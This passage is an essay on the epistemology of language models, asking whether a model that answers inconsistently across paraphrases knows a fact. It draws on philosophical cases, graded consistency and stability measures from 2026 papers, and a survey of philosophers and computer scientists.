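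Whether a model has beliefs also depends on what we count as the believer. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in these probabilities came from differences between the lines of reasoning. So the beliefs may belong partly to the model in a particular conversation, not only to its weights. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models have robust internal representations of the world, but leave open whether their outputs are stable enough for full beliefs and desires.

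### The model knows but cannot always say

People often fail to produce something they know. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described Jean, who insists that he knows no English history. When a friend asks when Elizabeth I died, Jean answers "1603" and thinks he is guessing. He gets several other dates right too, and it turns out he learned them at school and has forgotten doing so. Radford concluded that Jean knew the date although he didn't believe it. Others have replied that Jean believed it without realising, or that he didn't know it.

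If Radford is right, a model might know that Canberra is the capital even if it gives that answer only for some wordings. Faghih and colleagues interpret at-least-one accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly in one or more wordings, as a measure of such hidden knowledge. For most factual questions, a blind guess would rarely be right, which supports their interpretation. So does Calderon and colleagues' finding that models store many facts they fail to recall.

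But with enough attempts, a model will sometimes be right by luck. A model that doesn't know an answer but has an independent 10% chance of guessing it each time has a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten wordings. A model whose answer varies between Canberra and Sydney will almost certainly name each at least once, so by the same reasoning it would also store the "fact" that Sydney is the capital.

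The pattern of wrong answers is more informative. If a model gives 1603 in four of ten wordings and a different wrong year in each of the other six, it has probably stored the right date. If it gives 1603 in four and 1588 in the other six, it favours the wrong date. Jean's case is persuasive for a similar reason. He gets several dates right on the first try, and his schooling explains how.

Jean is also hesitant, which makes him most like a model that abstains on some wordings. A model that answers "Sydney" without hesitation is more like a pupil who confidently writes 1603 on one exam paper and 1588 on another. We might say the pupil had the right date somewhere in her memory, but we would be reluctant to say she knew it.

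### Knowledge relative to the prompt

The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo give an account of divided minds that avoids a single verdict on whether someone knows something. Most people struggle to name an English word that ends in "mt", but say yes at once when asked whether "dreamt" is such a word. It seems wrong to say simply that they knew this all along, or that they didn't. Elga and Rayo propose describing a mind with a table that lists the information available for each task. The table below applies this idea to the "mt" puzzle and to the model.

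| Who | Task | What is available for it |
|---|---|---|
| A typical English speaker | Name a word that ends in "mt" | Nothing useful |
| The same speaker | Say whether "dreamt" ends in "mt" | That it does |
| The model | Answer "What is the capital of Australia?" | That it is Canberra |
| The model | Answer "Which city is Australia's capital?" | The false claim that it is Sydney |

On this account, the model knows the capital for the purpose of answering the first prompt but not the second, and there is no further question of whether it really knows. The account fits some of the experiments well. Calderon and colleagues found that models could pick an answer from a list when they couldn't produce it, much as people recognise "dreamt". The account also fits a model that can say when Mark Twain died but not when Samuel Clemens did.

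Paraphrases are harder to treat as separate tasks. Finding a word by its last two letters is a different task from checking a word that somebody has supplied, which explains why the speaker can do only one of them. But "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" are the same task, and calling them separate tasks only restates that the model gets one right and the other wrong.

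If every string counts as its own task, knowledge also becomes far too easy to attain. A program that answers "Canberra" whenever a prompt has an odd number of characters would know Australia's capital relative to half of all possible wordings. And a user who asks whether a model knows the capital usually wants to know whether to trust it when she asks in her own words, and she can't learn that from a verdict about somebody else's prompt.

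### Knowledge without safety

The argument from the failed paraphrase assumes that knowledge must be safe. *Safety*, a chapter of the book *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge*, discusses a well-known counterexample that Juan Comesaña published in 2005. Andy is giving a Halloween party at a house that is hard to find, so he has Judy stand at a crossroads and direct people down the left-hand road. He doesn't want Michael to come. If Judy sees Michael, she will give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right-hand road.

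One guest seriously considers disguising himself as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. Judy tells him that the party is down the left road, and he believes her. Comesaña holds that the guest now knows where the party is. But the guest could easily have worn the disguise, and then Judy would have told him the same thing, and he would have believed her and been wrong. If Comesaña is right, the guest has knowledge that isn't safe.

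*Safety* replies that the guest had already decided against the disguise when he reached the crossroads, so the worlds in which he looks like Michael were no longer close and his belief was safe. The chapter contrasts this with a case in which Judy tosses a coin to decide whether the party will move. There the guest doesn't seem to know where the party is even if the coin lands the right way, because it could easily have landed the other way. Comesaña also considered a guest who tosses a coin to decide whether to wear the disguise. He thought that this guest would still know, but according to the chapter it is more natural to say that he wouldn't.

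This reply has an awkward result when applied to prompts. Suppose a user considers both wordings of the question about Australia and chooses "What is the capital of Australia?" By the same reasoning, the other wording is no longer a close possibility, so "Canberra" is safe, even though the user's choice has not made the model more reliable. Most users don't deliberate over their wording, so they are more like the guest who tosses a coin.

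Guindon (2025), in *Luck and normative achievements*, argues against safety mainly by analogy. Neither a justified belief nor a morally worthy action can be a mere accident, but both are possible even when things could easily have gone differently. For example, a woman who rescues a dog from a burning house deserves credit even if her elderly neighbours could easily have been at home, in which case she would have wrongly saved the dog instead of them. Guindon sees no principled reason to treat knowledge differently, although he accepts that the analogy doesn't strictly prove his conclusion.

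He also gives an example of unsafe knowledge. Efe plans to paint the red walls of her gallery white and light them with red spotlights for Fahim's birthday. The shop sells her blue paint by mistake, so she leaves the walls and the lights alone. Fahim arrives, sees red walls and believes that they are red. Surely he knows this, though he could easily have been looking at white walls under red light. The reply to the Halloween case works less well here, because it requires that whatever makes the error a remote possibility not be a matter of luck, and the shop's mistake was pure luck.

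Even if this persuades us to give up safety, the model may still not know. Guindon still holds that knowledge requires a true belief to come from the believer's own abilities. Fahim's eyesight is good, and he would have been wrong only because someone had arranged misleading lights. But "Which city is Australia's capital?" is as clear as the original question, so when the model gets it wrong, its own ability has failed. Someone who rejects safety therefore still has a reason to doubt that the model's ability produced "Canberra" in reply to the original.

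### Degrees instead of a verdict

A model that names the right city in 99 of 100 wordings is much more reliable than one that does so in only half. Two measures from 2026 replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score, although neither scores answers across paraphrases.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, published in January, measure how well a model answers questions related to the original one. For Canberra, these might ask which territory the city is in or where Australia's parliament sits. Let $\hat p^*$ be the share of attempts in which the model answers the original question correctly, and $\hat p_i$ the share for related question $i$. With $m$ related questions, the neighbourhood consistency score is

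$$S=\hat p^*\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat p_i^{\,1/m}$$

If the model always answers the original question correctly, and answers three related questions correctly 100%, 80% and 50% of the time, its score is 0.74. If it never answers one of them correctly, its score is 0.

The measure is meant to detect fragile answers that testing by repetition misses. Xu and colleagues found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30, but its accuracy on them fell to 33.8% when they added misleading context. In their main tests, they ranked such questions by neighbourhood consistency and exposed the model to simulated peers who gave a wrong answer or talked about a tempting wrong one. Accuracy fell to 82.4% for the 35% of questions with the highest consistency and to 70.8% for the 35% with the lowest. Three other models showed a similar gap.

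A paraphrase test rewords a single question, whereas this measure asks different questions. A model could therefore score highly by knowing a lot about Canberra and still answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital in an awkward wording. The reverse is also possible, since people can know that Canberra is the capital and hardly anything else about the city. The stress tests also give the model false or distracting information, which a paraphrase doesn't.

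Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, published in September, ask whether a belief survives alongside the model's other opinions. Suppose a model believes equally strongly that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also thinks that Oslo might be in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. Let $X$ be the set of other statements that the model doesn't reject, and $t$ the threshold for belief. The stability of a belief $P$ is

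$$\gamma(P)=\frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ in } X \text{ with } \Pr(P\mid x)>t}{\text{number of statements in } X}$$

If the belief's probability stays above the threshold given 180 of 200 such statements, its stability is 0.9. Dies and colleagues estimate the probabilities by applying probes to the model as it processes sentences of the form "Given x, P". The threshold is the lowest probability the probe gives to any statement it classes as believed. It can be below one half because the probe has three categories: true, false and neither.

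Dies and colleagues tested 12 open models, all released by March 2025. Average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The strength of a belief on its own explained less than half of the variation in stability. They then paired beliefs of similar strength and had a simulated user challenge each belief three times. The model's confidence in the less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the difference was statistically clear in only 11 of those 30.

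This measure adds information to a statement without changing its wording, so it too could miss a failure under paraphrase. A very stable belief can also be false, for example if a model believed that Sydney was Australia's capital whatever else it considered. Dies and colleagues therefore advise against maximising the score.

A paraphrase score would be easy to define, for example as the share of ordinary wordings of a question that a model answers correctly. It is less clear that this would be a degree of knowledge, since it sounds odd to say that one person knows that Canberra is the capital more than another does. A user deciding whether to rely on the answer also still needs a cut-off, so the yes-or-no question of whether the model knows the answer remains.

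### Five definitions and a survey

Fierro and colleagues adapt five definitions of knowledge from philosophy to language models. None includes safety, but each leads to a verdict on the model that answers both Canberra and Sydney, or at least shows what the verdict depends on.

| A model knows p if … | Does it know that Canberra is the capital? |
|---|---|
| p is true, and the model believes p, everything that follows from p and nothing that conflicts with it | No, if "Sydney" expresses a belief |
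| p is true, and the model believes p with some justification | Perhaps, if it is confident enough and can give sound reasons |
| p is in the model's store of knowledge | Nobody can say, because nobody has found such a store |
| p is true, and the model believes p only because it aims at the truth | Only if the answer came from something like recall and not a guess |
| p is true, and believing p generally leads to correct beliefs on relevant matters | Probably, if "Sydney" is a rare exception |

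The third definition is supposed to capture Williamson's view that knowledge can't be analysed into simpler parts. That view doesn't involve a store, however, and it comes with a safety condition that the definition leaves out. Fierro and colleagues advise against using the definition if it means only that a model knows whatever it outputs, because the model would then "know" both Canberra and Sydney.

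They illustrate the differences with Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. It answered that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. By the first definition, it didn't know that platypuses are mammals, because its other two answers imply that they aren't. By the second, it did, because it could explain step by step why they count as mammals. It also met the fifth definition, since the claim that mammals don't lay eggs is nearly always right.

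Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). The table counts ratings of 4 or 5 as agreement and 1 or 2 as disagreement.

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
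| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Store of knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Belief that aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that leads to correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The most popular definition overall is also one of the hardest to apply because researchers would need to distinguish recall from guessing inside the network. The first row is hard to interpret because the survey described true belief without the demanding condition about everything that follows from a belief. Fierro and colleagues also suspect that the word "useful" in their statement of the last definition put some people off, so these answers may have depended on wording too.

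Among the philosophers, 54% said that language models don't have knowledge now and 11% said that they do. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. More people in both groups thought that models could have knowledge in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists). The survey is from 2024, and respondents might well judge today's far more capable models differently.
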